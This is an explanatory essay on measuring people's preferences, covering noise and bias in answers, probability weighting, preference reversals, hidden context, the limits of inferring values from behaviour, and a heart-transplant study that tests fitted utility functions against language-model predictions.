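The assistant can reduce the errors by exaggerating the trade-off. Flat A scores 0.4 higher than C for quiet and 0.5 lower for the commute. The assistant could instead compare a flat that scores 0.8 for quiet and 0 for the commute with one that scores 0 for quiet and 1 for the commute. A w of 5/9 still separates the two answers, but the difference in utility doubles to 0.08 and the chance of a wrong answer falls from 31% to 17%. This works only if the linear formula holds for such extreme flats, and if people judge them as reliably as they judge realistic ones.

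### What repeating a question buys

The assistant could also ask the same question several times and go with the majority, but this helps less when errors are more likely. For "A or B?", asking three times reduces the chance of a wrong result from 6% to 1%. For "A or C?", asking three times only reduces it from 31% to 23%. Asking nine times reduces it to 11%, and getting below 5% takes 17.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. Someone who remembers their earlier answer may repeat it, and asking again doesn't remove a bias that pushes every answer in the same direction.

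Asking a new question about the same trade-off often reveals more than repeating an old one. In Chen and Liu's analysis, the error in the estimated utilities shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. This holds only if the comparisons are varied enough to determine every unknown utility. If they are repeats or combinations of one another, the error may never shrink to zero, however many the person answers.

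Repeating a question does at least show how noisy the person's answers are. Someone who gives the same answer all nine times is either very consistent or facing an easy choice, while someone who splits five to four is either careless or close to indifferent.

### Separating noise from strength of preference

The assistant can't tell from one repeated question which of these explanations is right. Suppose the person chooses A over C 69% of the time. This fits a w of 0.6 with a sensitivity of 20, but it also fits a w of 0.644 with a sensitivity of 10, because the difference in utility is then twice as large and the person is half as sensitive to it.

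Other questions can separate the two explanations. The first person would choose C over B 88% of the time, and the second 77% of the time. But it takes dozens of answers to tell those percentages apart with any confidence.

This is possible only because the weights in the flat formula sum to 1, which fixes its scale. If the weights could be any positive numbers, doubling both of them and halving β would leave the choice probabilities unchanged for every possible question. As Chen and Liu point out, we can learn only the ratio of utility to noise from choices alone. They use the usual utility scale from 0 to 1 and express the noise relative to that range.

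An estimate of β reflects both how carefully someone answers and how much they care about the options. Someone who answers carefully but cares little about which flat they get can have the same β as someone who cares a great deal but answers in a hurry. A system that combined several people's utilities without putting them on a common scale would give more influence to whoever answered more consistently, whether or not they cared more.

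### Estimating the utilities and the noise together

Chen and Liu's 2026 method estimates a utility function over a single quantity, such as an investor's wealth. The investor compares pairs of lotteries, and the method uses maximum likelihood to find the utility function and noise level that together make the observed answers most probable.

There are infinitely many possible utility functions, but the answers depend only on the utilities of the payoffs that appear in the lotteries, so it is enough to estimate those utilities and join the points with straight lines. The method's restrictions on the function's shape become simple constraints on the slopes of these lines. The resulting problem is convex, so any solution that is locally best is also the best overall.

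With N different payoffs and K comparison questions, the possible error has two parts. One shrinks like 1/N, because more payoffs give a more detailed picture of the curve. The other scales like √(N/K), because each extra payoff adds a number to estimate from the same answers. To make both parts shrink, the number of questions has to grow faster than the number of payoffs. Chen and Liu suggest working in rounds. In each round, the questioner asks varied questions about the current payoffs, then one question that introduces a new payoff. After R rounds, the number of payoffs is roughly proportional to R and the number of questions to R².

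The method estimates infinite noise when every allowed utility function would, on balance, give the rejected lotteries at least as much expected utility as the chosen ones. This is a warning that the answers are close to random or that the assumed shape of the utility function is wrong. If some allowed function fits every answer, the estimated noise falls to the lowest level the designer permits.

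The slip in the flat example belongs to the second case. "C over A" and "C over B" fit every w between 0.4 and 0.556, so maximum likelihood would estimate that the person is almost perfectly accurate and would confidently rule out the true value of w. A short interview without contradictions gives very little information about how often someone makes errors. The assistant has to repeat some questions or start from an error rate measured in other people.

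### How often people change their answers

When people choose between lotteries, they are consistent about 75–85% of the time on average, according to evidence that Chen and Liu cite. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) studied moral choices in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asking the same people some of the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, three designed to be easy and three to be controversial. The researchers varied the order of the patients and their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

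People departed from their usual answer 10 to 18% of the time on average for controversial pairs, but 1% of the time or less for easy pairs, which is strong evidence against a fixed error rate. Individuals ranged from perfect consistency to an even split between the two answers. In the larger of the two studies, only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

These percentages make people look slightly more consistent than they would if an interviewer asked each question twice. Someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will contradict themselves on about 24% of the questions.

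Misclicks don't seem to be the main cause of the unusual answers. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in under 2% of trials. Haste doesn't seem to explain the unusual answers either. For one controversial pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for usual answers, and they were also slower for the other two pairs.

Boerstler and colleagues fitted a linear formula to each person's choices and found that the best predictor of unstable answers was how similar the formula's scores were for the two patients. The logistic model predicts this, but the test was partly circular. The researchers fitted the formula to all of a person's answers, including the repeated ones, so giving different answers about the same pair would itself have pulled the two scores together.

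The studies were also small, with 19 and 52 people in the analysis. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. These participants changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6 to 20% of the time on average. The rate was lowest when nearly all the features favoured the same patient.

This study also found more instability on close calls, and it avoided the circularity by fitting the formula only to pairs that weren't repeated. But its measure of closeness mixes up scale and noise, because an erratic person's answers produce small fitted weights, which make every pair look close. Boerstler and colleagues had avoided this problem by rescaling each person's weights to the same size. The two studies have different weaknesses but both found more instability on close calls, so the effect is probably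 real.

Keswani and colleagues then tested how well models could predict people's choices. They divided participants at the median on two measures: how often their answers changed, and how much the models fitted to their separate sessions differed. When a neural network was trained on each person's own answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. A language model trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors in every group.

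### Is it noise around a fixed function?

All the response models above assume that the person has one utility function and sometimes fails to express it. According to LessWrong's *Utility extraction*, the two algorithms that Nielsen and Jensen published in 2004 make the same assumption.

Alternatively, the function itself may vary. *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions* (2018) mentions work that treats utility as inherently random, and notes behavioural evidence that people tend to construct their preferences while answering questions. In the flat example, w would then change from one answer to the next.

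The two explanations predict different mistakes. Flat C is better on both attributes than flat H, which scores 0.55 on each. Under the logistic model, someone with a w of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 20 picks H over C 14% of the time. If only w varies, they never pick H, because C is better for every w. An assistant could include a few questions like this to find out which explanation fits a particular person.

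Several findings from the kidney studies are compatible with a fixed utility function, though they look like evidence against one. Keswani and colleagues argue that instability isn't just random noise, because it is associated with difficult choices and longer deliberation. But a fixed function with logistic noise also produces more errors on difficult choices. Lower accuracy in predicting unstable people's answers is also compatible with a fixed function, because random errors can't be reliably predicted.

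Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, only about six percentage points more than models of different people. For simulated participants who followed a fixed rule, the agreement was about 88%, and the researchers took the lower figure for real people as evidence that people change how they decide. But the simulated participants never made mistakes. Adding random errors to their answers would also have lowered the agreement, so the comparison can't distinguish random errors from changes in how people decide.

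The evidence from timing is harder to explain by random errors. If a person's utility function is fixed and the amount of noise is constant, a model trained on Monday's answers should predict Friday's as well as it predicts Tuesday's. Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session and tested them on later answers. For the people who were unstable on both measures, prediction errors grew with the number of questions between training and testing. The trend was significant for three of the four training sessions and narrowly missed significance for the other. Models trained on different sessions also agreed slightly less as the time between the sessions increased (a correlation of −0.12).

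Growing fatigue could explain the rising errors without any change in the utility function, but it explains the falling agreement less well. If people's answers become steadily noisier, the first and last sessions together contain about as much noise as two sessions in the middle, so agreement shouldn't depend much on the length of the gap between sessions.

Among people whose answers were relatively stable, choices also came to depend on fewer features of the patients over the sessions. Random errors around a fixed utility function wouldn't produce such a trend. People may have been working out what they cared about, or they may have been tired and taking shortcuts. We can't tell which from the choices alone, but the explanation affects whether the earlier or later choices should count.

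Neither study shows how much of the instability is noise and how much is change in the utility function. Keswani and colleagues showed the repeated pairs twice in each session, which allows a more direct test. People should contradict themselves more often between sessions than within a session if their utility function drifts, and equally often if it is fixed. However, people with a fixed function could also contradict themselves less within a session if they remember their earlier answer and repeat it.

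For a single half-hour interview, noise around a fixed function is probably a good enough assumption for most people. Over longer periods, it matters whether the function fluctuates or changes permanently. Suppose half of someone's answers reflect a w of 0.3 and half a w of 0.7. A model with a fixed function will produce an estimate near 0.5, which becomes less uncertain with every answer, and recommend flat C. If w swings back and forth with the person's mood, C is a good recommendation, because it is worth 0.65 to them on average and the other two flats are worth 0.6. If w has moved from 0.3 to 0.7 for good, C is worth 0.13 less to them than flat A. Giving recent answers more weight would guard against this, but would leave fewer answers to average out the slips.

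## Detecting answers that are distorted in a consistent direction

Repeating a question can average out random errors, but not a bias that pushes every answer the same way. Suppose an outcome's true utility to someone is 0.71, but their answers scatter around 0.90, typically by 0.06 in either direction. The average of 100 answers will probably be within about 0.01 of 0.90. The extra answers make the assistant more confident without bringing its estimate closer to 0.71.

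### Gambles and distorted probabilities

A standard gamble can produce exactly this error. The assistant assumes that a 90% chance of the best outcome is worth 0.9 to the person. But people tend to give high probabilities too little weight and low probabilities too much. Cumulative prospect theory, the best-known psychological model of risky choice, describes this with a weighting function. A common version is:

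g(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

A probability of 0.9 then counts as about 0.71, and a probability of 0.1 as about 0.19. Someone whose true utility for an outcome is 0.71 will be indifferent between that outcome and a 90% chance of the best one, so the assistant records a utility of 0.90, however often it asks. At the low end of the scale it errs in the opposite direction, recording 0.10 for an outcome worth 0.19.

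Suppose the person looking for a flat has a w of 0.5, so flat C is best for them. Flat A is worth 0.6 to them, but they say it is as good as a 79% chance of a perfect flat. The assistant concludes that w is 0.74 and recommends A. Asking the same question about C would reveal a problem, because the person would say 85%, but C is worth at most 0.7 under the formula. The formula could be wrong, or the person could be distorting probabilities. A direct choice between A and C involves no probabilities, and the person picks C, which implies that w is below 5/9. The answers to the two kinds of question therefore imply conflicting values of w, and repeating only one kind would not have revealed the conflict.

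Hines and Larson (2010), in *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects*, measured how this distortion affects a regret guarantee. They simulated users who weight probabilities by the curve above and questioned them with Wang and Boutilier's method until the minimax regret was at most 0.01. In 31.5% of the runs, the user lost more than the guarantee allowed, and in 4% the excess was over 0.15. The test was hard because the users faced a 95% chance of a smaller prize or an 85% chance of the top prize, and the distortion matters a lot at such high probabilities.

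### Questions that cancel the distortion

An assistant could try to correct the answers by applying the inverse of the weighting function. But it would need to know the person's own function, and Hines and Larson note that fitted curves of this kind have described groups better than individuals.

They redesigned the questions instead, so that the weights cancel out. Their method depends on finding one probability, p*, for which g(p*) is exactly half of g(1 − p*). For the curve above, p* is about 0.243. For someone who takes probabilities at face value, it is 1/3. The assistant then takes two outcomes whose utilities it knows, s and a better one t, and asks the person to name an outcome v that would make these two gambles equally good:

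- a p* chance of t, and otherwise s
- a 1 − p* chance of v, and otherwise s

If the person is indifferent, then g(p*)[u(t) − u(s)] = g(1 − p*)[u(v) − u(s)], so the utility of v is halfway between those of s and t. For example, if s is nothing and t is $100, a person like Hines and Larson's simulated users would name about $45. The assistant can then repeat the question using v to find the quarter points, and so on, without learning the rest of the weighting curve.

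Finding p* took 14 extra questions on average, which is a lot when the main experiments allowed at most 20 of the other questions. None of the extra questions reduced the regret. To find p*, the assistant also needs an outcome twice as good as the best one available. That is easy to arrange with money, but no flat can score more than 1 on both attributes. The person also has to name exact points of indifference, whereas in a standard gamble they only have to choose. Hines and Larson doubted that people could answer some of these questions accurately enough. They tested only simulated users, and Hines still listed human experiments as future work in *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* (2011).

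The new questions unexpectedly reduced regret faster than standard gambles even for simulated users who didn't distort probabilities, if we leave out the 14 extra questions. This is probably because each answer gives an exact value.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The form of a question can also reverse a person's ranking. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of bets with similar expected values. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

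Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran two more experiments, one with buying prices and one in which 14 students played for real money after careful instruction. The table shows how often choices and prices conflicted in each direction, as a share of all pairs.

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
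| --- | --- | --- |
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Selling prices, real money | 32.1% | 4.8% |

The lopsidedness shows that these are not just slips. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to explain the figures with a model in which each person has one true ranking and makes random errors, with separate error rates for choosing and pricing. No possible parameter values fitted the data. The closest-fitting version of the model predicts equal numbers in the two columns.

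Repeating a question doesn't reveal a consistent distortion. In an interview transcript, Lichtenstein and Slovic record a student who chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times. He also priced each bet three times, and always priced the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and 550 points against 400 each time for the safe bet. An assistant that asked only for choices, or only for prices, would have found him almost perfectly consistent.

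Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough for the odds and the possible loss. They have no such starting point when they choose between bets. The second experiment supports this. The size of the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's prize predicted which bet people priced higher, but not which they chose. The difference in possible losses predicted their choices but not their prices.

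Experience with gambling doesn't seem to remove the effect, because Lichtenstein and Slovic also found it among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). People don't always accept that they have made a mistake. After the real-money experiment, the researchers pressed 11 students to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after hearing how someone could use their stated preferences to take points from them repeatedly. The other two refused and insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

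### Wording and order

The wording of a question can change the answer even when the format stays the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first programme was chosen by 72% of them. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, and only 22% chose it. Because the groups were separate, the results don't show which individuals would have switched, but the gap implies that the wording decided the answer for about half of them.

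Another of their experiments is directly relevant to the standard gamble, which always includes a sure option. When respondents chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, 42% took the $30 option. A different group faced the same odds in two stages. They had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, and had to choose in advance whether they would then receive $30 for sure or an 80% chance of $45. In this group, 74% chose the $30, which was certain only if they reached the second stage. Some participants in each group, picked at random, played for real money.

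The order in which people think of reasons may also affect their answers. According to Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan's query theory, people reach a judgement by asking themselves a series of questions, and the earlier questions produce more reasons than the later ones. This would explain why owners typically ask more for an object than buyers will pay. Owners think first about why they would keep it, and buyers about why they might not want it. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every reason for a higher price came first, sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the researchers told people to start with the reasons they would normally consider last, the price gap shrank or disappeared.

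An assistant that always asks about noise before the commute may get a different w from one that always asks about the commute first. Randomising the order turns some of this bias into random error, which averaging can reduce. It also lets the assistant measure the effect by comparing answers from the two orders. But the comparison doesn't show which order gives the right answer, and a difference might mean that the person had no settled preference to distort.

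### Context that the assistant never records

Answers can also depend on something missing from the data, such as who answered, the standard they had in mind, or their mood. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context.

Suppose someone's w is 0.3 on the 60% of days when they have slept well, and 0.9 after a noisy night. The assistant asks them to compare every pair of flats equally often and doesn't record how they slept.

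| Flat | Utility after a good night | Utility after a noisy night | Average utility | Average share of comparisons won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.632 | 40% |
| B | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.576 | 60% |
| C | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.646 | 50% |

If the assistant fits the logistic model with a separate utility for each flat, it will rank B first, although B has the lowest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data, this kind of fit always ranks options by their average chance of beating another option, as a voting rule called the Borda count does. Here the nights play the role of voters, and good nights outnumber noisy ones. B beats C by only 0.05 on a good night and loses to it by 0.25 after a noisy one, but a comparison records only which flat won.

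The same thing happens when the answers come from different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, even though low-income students would benefit far more from the information than the other users benefit from not seeing it.

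They also proved that no method can always recover the average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct if the context adds random variation that is independent and has the same distribution for every option, which is roughly what the response models for random errors assume. It can be wrong when the context affects some options more than others, as a noisy night does with flats A and B.

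They propose estimating a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded may be affecting the answers. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the visible features explained 89% of the variation in utility when the data covered only helpfulness and 77% when it covered only harmlessness, but 53% when the two were mixed. The method therefore detected the mixture without seeing any labels. In the example of the flats, asking how the person slept would be simpler than using this method.

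### Judging behaviour by its shortfall

When a system asks people to compare two short clips of behaviour, such as a robot's movements, its designers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. They call this shortfall "regret", but unlike max regret, it doesn't involve uncertainty about what the person wants.

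If one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape, the first has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet. Most people would probably still prefer the second, because its driver took the best action available.

Knox and colleagues taught people the dollar rewards in a simulated delivery task, then asked them to compare clips of a van. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On answers the models hadn't seen, the average prediction error was 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.57 for the shortfall model, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. Even among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

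The difference in scores is modest, but the choice of model can reverse the goal that a system learns. Suppose each step towards a destination loses 1 point. If each step earned 1 point instead, the best plan would be to avoid arriving. The total-reward model predicts the same answers in both cases when the clips are of equal length, because adding the same amount to every step raises both totals equally. The shortfall model predicts different answers because its predictions depend on the best plan.

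The shortfall model makes its own assumptions, namely that people recognise good decisions when they see them, which is harder in unfamiliar tasks, and that they prefer a good decision with a bad result to a lucky mistake. When Knox and colleagues used the human answers to train a simulated van, both models led to near-optimal driving with enough data, but the shortfall model did so more often with little data.

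### Why answers can't separate values from errors

Knox and colleagues could compare their models because the models predicted different answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider explanations that predict identical answers. They describe a person as a reward function (what the person values) paired with a planner (the rule that turns those values into behaviour, including any mistakes). We see only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce it.

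Their argument is about observed actions, but it applies equally to answers. Suppose someone says they prefer C to both A and B. Each row of the table explains those answers perfectly.

| What the person values | How they answer | Best flat for them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet and the commute, with a w of 0.45 | They pick the better flat | C |
| The exact opposite | They always pick the worse flat | A |
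| Nothing | They give fixed replies out of habit | Any |
| Giving these particular replies | They do what they value | Any |

More questions won't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover every answer the person would give. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that we can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly.

The natural response is that the first explanation is simpler than its rivals. Scientists constantly choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue as follows:

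1. Any explanation has to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the behaviour directly.
2. "They value nothing and follow these fixed rules" adds only a few instructions to that program, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the values and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so the opposite explanation is about as short as the true one.
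4. The true explanation has to specify the person's biases in detail. It would have to include, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. So it is probably longer than the empty explanations.

The second and third steps follow from a proof, provided that the programming language can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. But the third step is enough to defeat the appeal to simplicity, because it means we cannot tell whether this person should have flat C or flat A.

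Nobody seriously believes that the person wants the opposite of what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that we must be relying on assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. In practice, we have to decide which ones to build in.

### What each way out assumes

Psychology can supply the assumptions, as prospect theory does. This rules out the absurd explanations but leaves some real disagreements. Suppose someone prefers a flat that scores 0.8 on both attributes to a 90% chance of a perfect flat and a 10% chance of the worst one. Their utility for the sure flat is 0.8. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.9, but the weighting curve reduces it to 0.71. The assistant should correct the weighting and take the gamble if the weighting is an error, but take the sure flat if it expresses a reasonable wish for security. Hines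 and Larson made the second assumption, since they included the weighting when they measured how much their simulated users had lost. Experiments can show that people weight probabilities this way, but not whether an adviser should respect the weighting.

Asking several kinds of question is a good way to find biases, as it was for the person with a w of 0.5, whose answers about gambles conflicted with their direct choices. If choices, prices and ratings all lead to the same flat, the result can't be due to a distortion peculiar to one format, though the formats could still share a bias. When the answers conflict, somebody still has to decide which to trust, and the students who refused to change theirs didn't think either answer was wrong.

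Looking at how people reach their answers could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who might want to win money or might want to lose to Bob to flatter him. In one hand, both aims lead her to the same move. If she calculates the odds from the cards, she seems to want the money. If she relies on Bob's confident manner and plays on because she expects to lose, she seems to want to flatter him. But to tell which she is doing, we have to know which parts of her reasoning represent cards, confidence and winning, and this is much harder with a brain than with a labelled program.

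Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, offer a more optimistic result about decisions under uncertainty. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Any doctor would make the same decision in an obvious case, so only uncertain cases reveal this doctor's priorities, by showing how probable a heart attack must be before the doctor treats it. If that probability is 10%, the doctor must consider missing a heart attack nine times as bad as treating someone who isn't having one.

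The method can work even for a doctor who makes poor use of the evidence. If the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, we can calculate the probabilities from those two measurements and still recover the trade-off. If we don't know what the doctor ignores, we may need to observe many more decisions, and the method works only under an extra technical condition.

Laidlaw and Russell avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result by adding assumptions. They assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which excludes a doctor with reversed values. They also assume that we know how likely patients with given symptoms are to be having a heart attack, and that the doctor follows the best rule available within some limited set. They further assume that the doctor minimises expected loss, which they acknowledge may not be true of people. If the doctor instead weights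 probabilities by the curve above, starting treatment at a 10% chance of a heart attack means that a missed heart attack is only about four times as bad as unnecessary treatment. A doctor who minimises expected loss and starts treatment at the same threshold would treat the same patients, so we could not distinguish the two by watching more of these decisions.

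## Testing the fitted function, with a heart transplant study as the worked case

A fitted utility function predicts how the person will answer new questions, so the assistant can test it before acting on it. A test can catch a wrong formula, a misleading set of answers or a preference that has since changed. A good result can't, however, rule out another explanation that predicts the same answers, such as that the person has reversed values and always picks the flat they value less.

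### Ways to test a utility function

The usual check is to fit the function to some of a person's answers and see how well it predicts the rest. Keswani and colleagues built a model for each participant, fitting it to 80% of that person's choices between kidney patients and testing it on the other 20%.

The wrong weights can pass this test if the held-out questions are too easy. Suppose someone's w is 0.6 and the assistant estimates 0.9. Both weights give the same predictions for "A or B?", "A or C?", "B or C?" and "E or F?", so these questions can't expose the error. The question "C or E?" can reveal it, because C is slightly better at 0.6 and E is much better at 0.9.

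Held-out questions also tend to resemble the ones used for fitting. A w of 0.5 perfectly fitted the answers of the person who judged flats by their worse feature, and the formula failed only when they compared a lopsided flat with a balanced one. So the test should include options unlike any in the interview. Economists face the same issue with models of choice. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) treats a model's portability to new settings as separate from its accuracy.

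The assistant can also show the person the decision the fitted function leads to. It's better to show the top two flats side by side without revealing which one the function favours, since people may defer to a recommendation. People can check the weights too. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who completed all five sessions to score and rank the patients' features themselves, then compared the results with what the models had learned.

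Finally, the assistant can repeat some questions. This doesn't test the function directly, but it shows how accurate any function could be.

### Why accuracy has a ceiling

If someone picks C over A nine times out of ten, a model given only the question can't be right more than 90% of the time, because it has to make the same prediction every time. The kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues imply a similar limit on accuracy. In the larger study, the limit averaged about 87% for the controversial pairs and was much higher for the easy ones.

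An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know how hard the questions were. If someone with a w of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 20 is asked each of the four easy questions above equally often, a model with their exact utility function will correctly predict only 87% of their answers.

The ceiling also depends on the model's inputs. If a person's w changes after a noisy night, a model given data on how they slept can do better than one without it.

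*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) proposes judging a model by how much of the predictable variation it captures. The measure is

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

where the baseline is a crude prediction such as a coin toss. To estimate the lowest achievable error, researchers can use a lookup table that learns the best prediction for each separate question. This takes many answers to each question, so for a single person it means a lot of repetition.

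An easier method is to ask people the same questions twice and divide the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. Researchers do this with "digital twins", language models that imitate a particular person based on that person's earlier answers. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset covering about 2,000 people, participants reproduced their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, with near misses on numerical questions counted as partly right. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the basic twins reached 71.7%, or about 88% of the human figure. But they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers tested, so high average accuracy can hide systematic failures.

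*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a score of 1.0 on this scale means the model predicts a person's answers as accurately as the person repeats them two weeks later. A model can score higher than that. Someone who gives their usual answer to a two-way question 90% of the time will give the same answer twice only 82% of the time, because either answer may be the unusual one. A model that always predicts the usual answer is right 90% of the time, so it scores about 1.1 (0.90/0.82).

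### Twenty-six people and six outcomes

In their heart transplant study, Zilberstein and colleagues tested the functions they fitted. Participants compared hypothetical results of a whole allocation system. The 26 participants came from academic communities, and 14 had doctorates. They each answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 people gave up during the interview, after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. The people who stayed may have been more patient and careful.

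The table shows the weights averaged over the participants, with the standard deviation as a measure of how much people differed.

| Outcome | Range | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life-years gained per donor heart | 5–22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival among patients without a transplant | 50–100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients who get a heart within a year | 40–100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
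| Transplant rate, patients from poor communities | 20–80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 20–80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0–1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each weight covers the whole range of its outcome. With these averages, one extra life-year per heart counts for as much as about four percentage points of waiting-list survival. People disagreed a lot, especially about patients who are hard to match. The standard deviation for that weight is larger than its mean, and no weight can be negative, so a few people probably cared about this outcome a great deal and most cared very little.

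### How well the functions predicted new answers

After the interview, each participant answered ten more questions, generated at random. The researchers scored each participant's fitted function against that participant's answers.

| Margin allowed | All answers | Without "too close to call" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

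With no margin, a reply of "too close to call" counts as correct only if the function gives the two options exactly the same value, which almost never happens. The 80.0% figure leaves out the 12 such replies among the 260 answers and is probably the fairest summary.

The result is respectable because every question required a trade-off. The squares of each profile's scores sum to 1, so no profile can be better than another on all six outcomes. But Zilberstein and colleagues don't report repeating any questions, so we don't know how consistently people would have answered, which limits how accurate any prediction could be. If they would have given their usual answers 90% of the time, the functions captured 75% of what was predictable beyond chance, and if 85% of the time, 86%.

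The figures with a margin are less impressive than they look. With a margin of 0.1, the function counts as wrong only if it rates the chosen option more than 0.1 below the other, so either choice is correct when the two ratings are within 0.1 of each other. If the random profiles were spread evenly over the permitted range, answers chosen by coin toss would score roughly 65 to 75%.

Ten questions are also too few to judge whether the formula suits a particular person. A function that predicts 80% of answers correctly will get six or fewer of ten questions right about one time in eight. Accuracy varied across people, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, and most of that variation could be chance.

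### Comparing the formula with language models

A language model might capture a threshold or an interaction that the linear formula misses, because it doesn't have to add up weighted scores. Zilberstein and colleagues tested this on the 13 participants who had explained at least one of their choices in writing. They gave three language models each person's earlier answers and explanations, and had the models predict that person's ten test answers.

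| Language model | Alone | With the linear function as a guide | Only for close calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.6% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.1% | 79.2% | 77.7% |

The linear function alone scored 82.3% for these people. The middle column shows the scores of language models prompted to override the function's prediction if the explanations gave them a reason to. They scored lower than the function, so their changes were wrong more often than right.

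This is some evidence for the linear formula, but with 130 test answers, the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four answers. Two of the language models are also small. A more direct test would be to fit a multiplicative or generalised additive formula to the same answers and see whether it predicted better. The 13 people who wrote explanations were also easier to predict than the others, whose functions were right only about 69% of the time. That may be because they took the questions more seriously, as Zilberstein and colleagues suggest, or because the formula suited them better.

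### From weights to a transplant policy

Zilberstein and colleagues then averaged the 26 functions and looked for a policy that would score well on the average. They trained a neural network on records from January to March 2019 to imitate a program that knew in advance which patients and donor hearts would arrive. They tested the network's policy in a simulation of April to December 2019. The table compares the network's policy with current US policy, which sorts patients into 68 priority tiers, and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life-years.

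| | Current policy | Most life-years | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life-years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Heart within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
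| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score on the elicited function | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best achievable score | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

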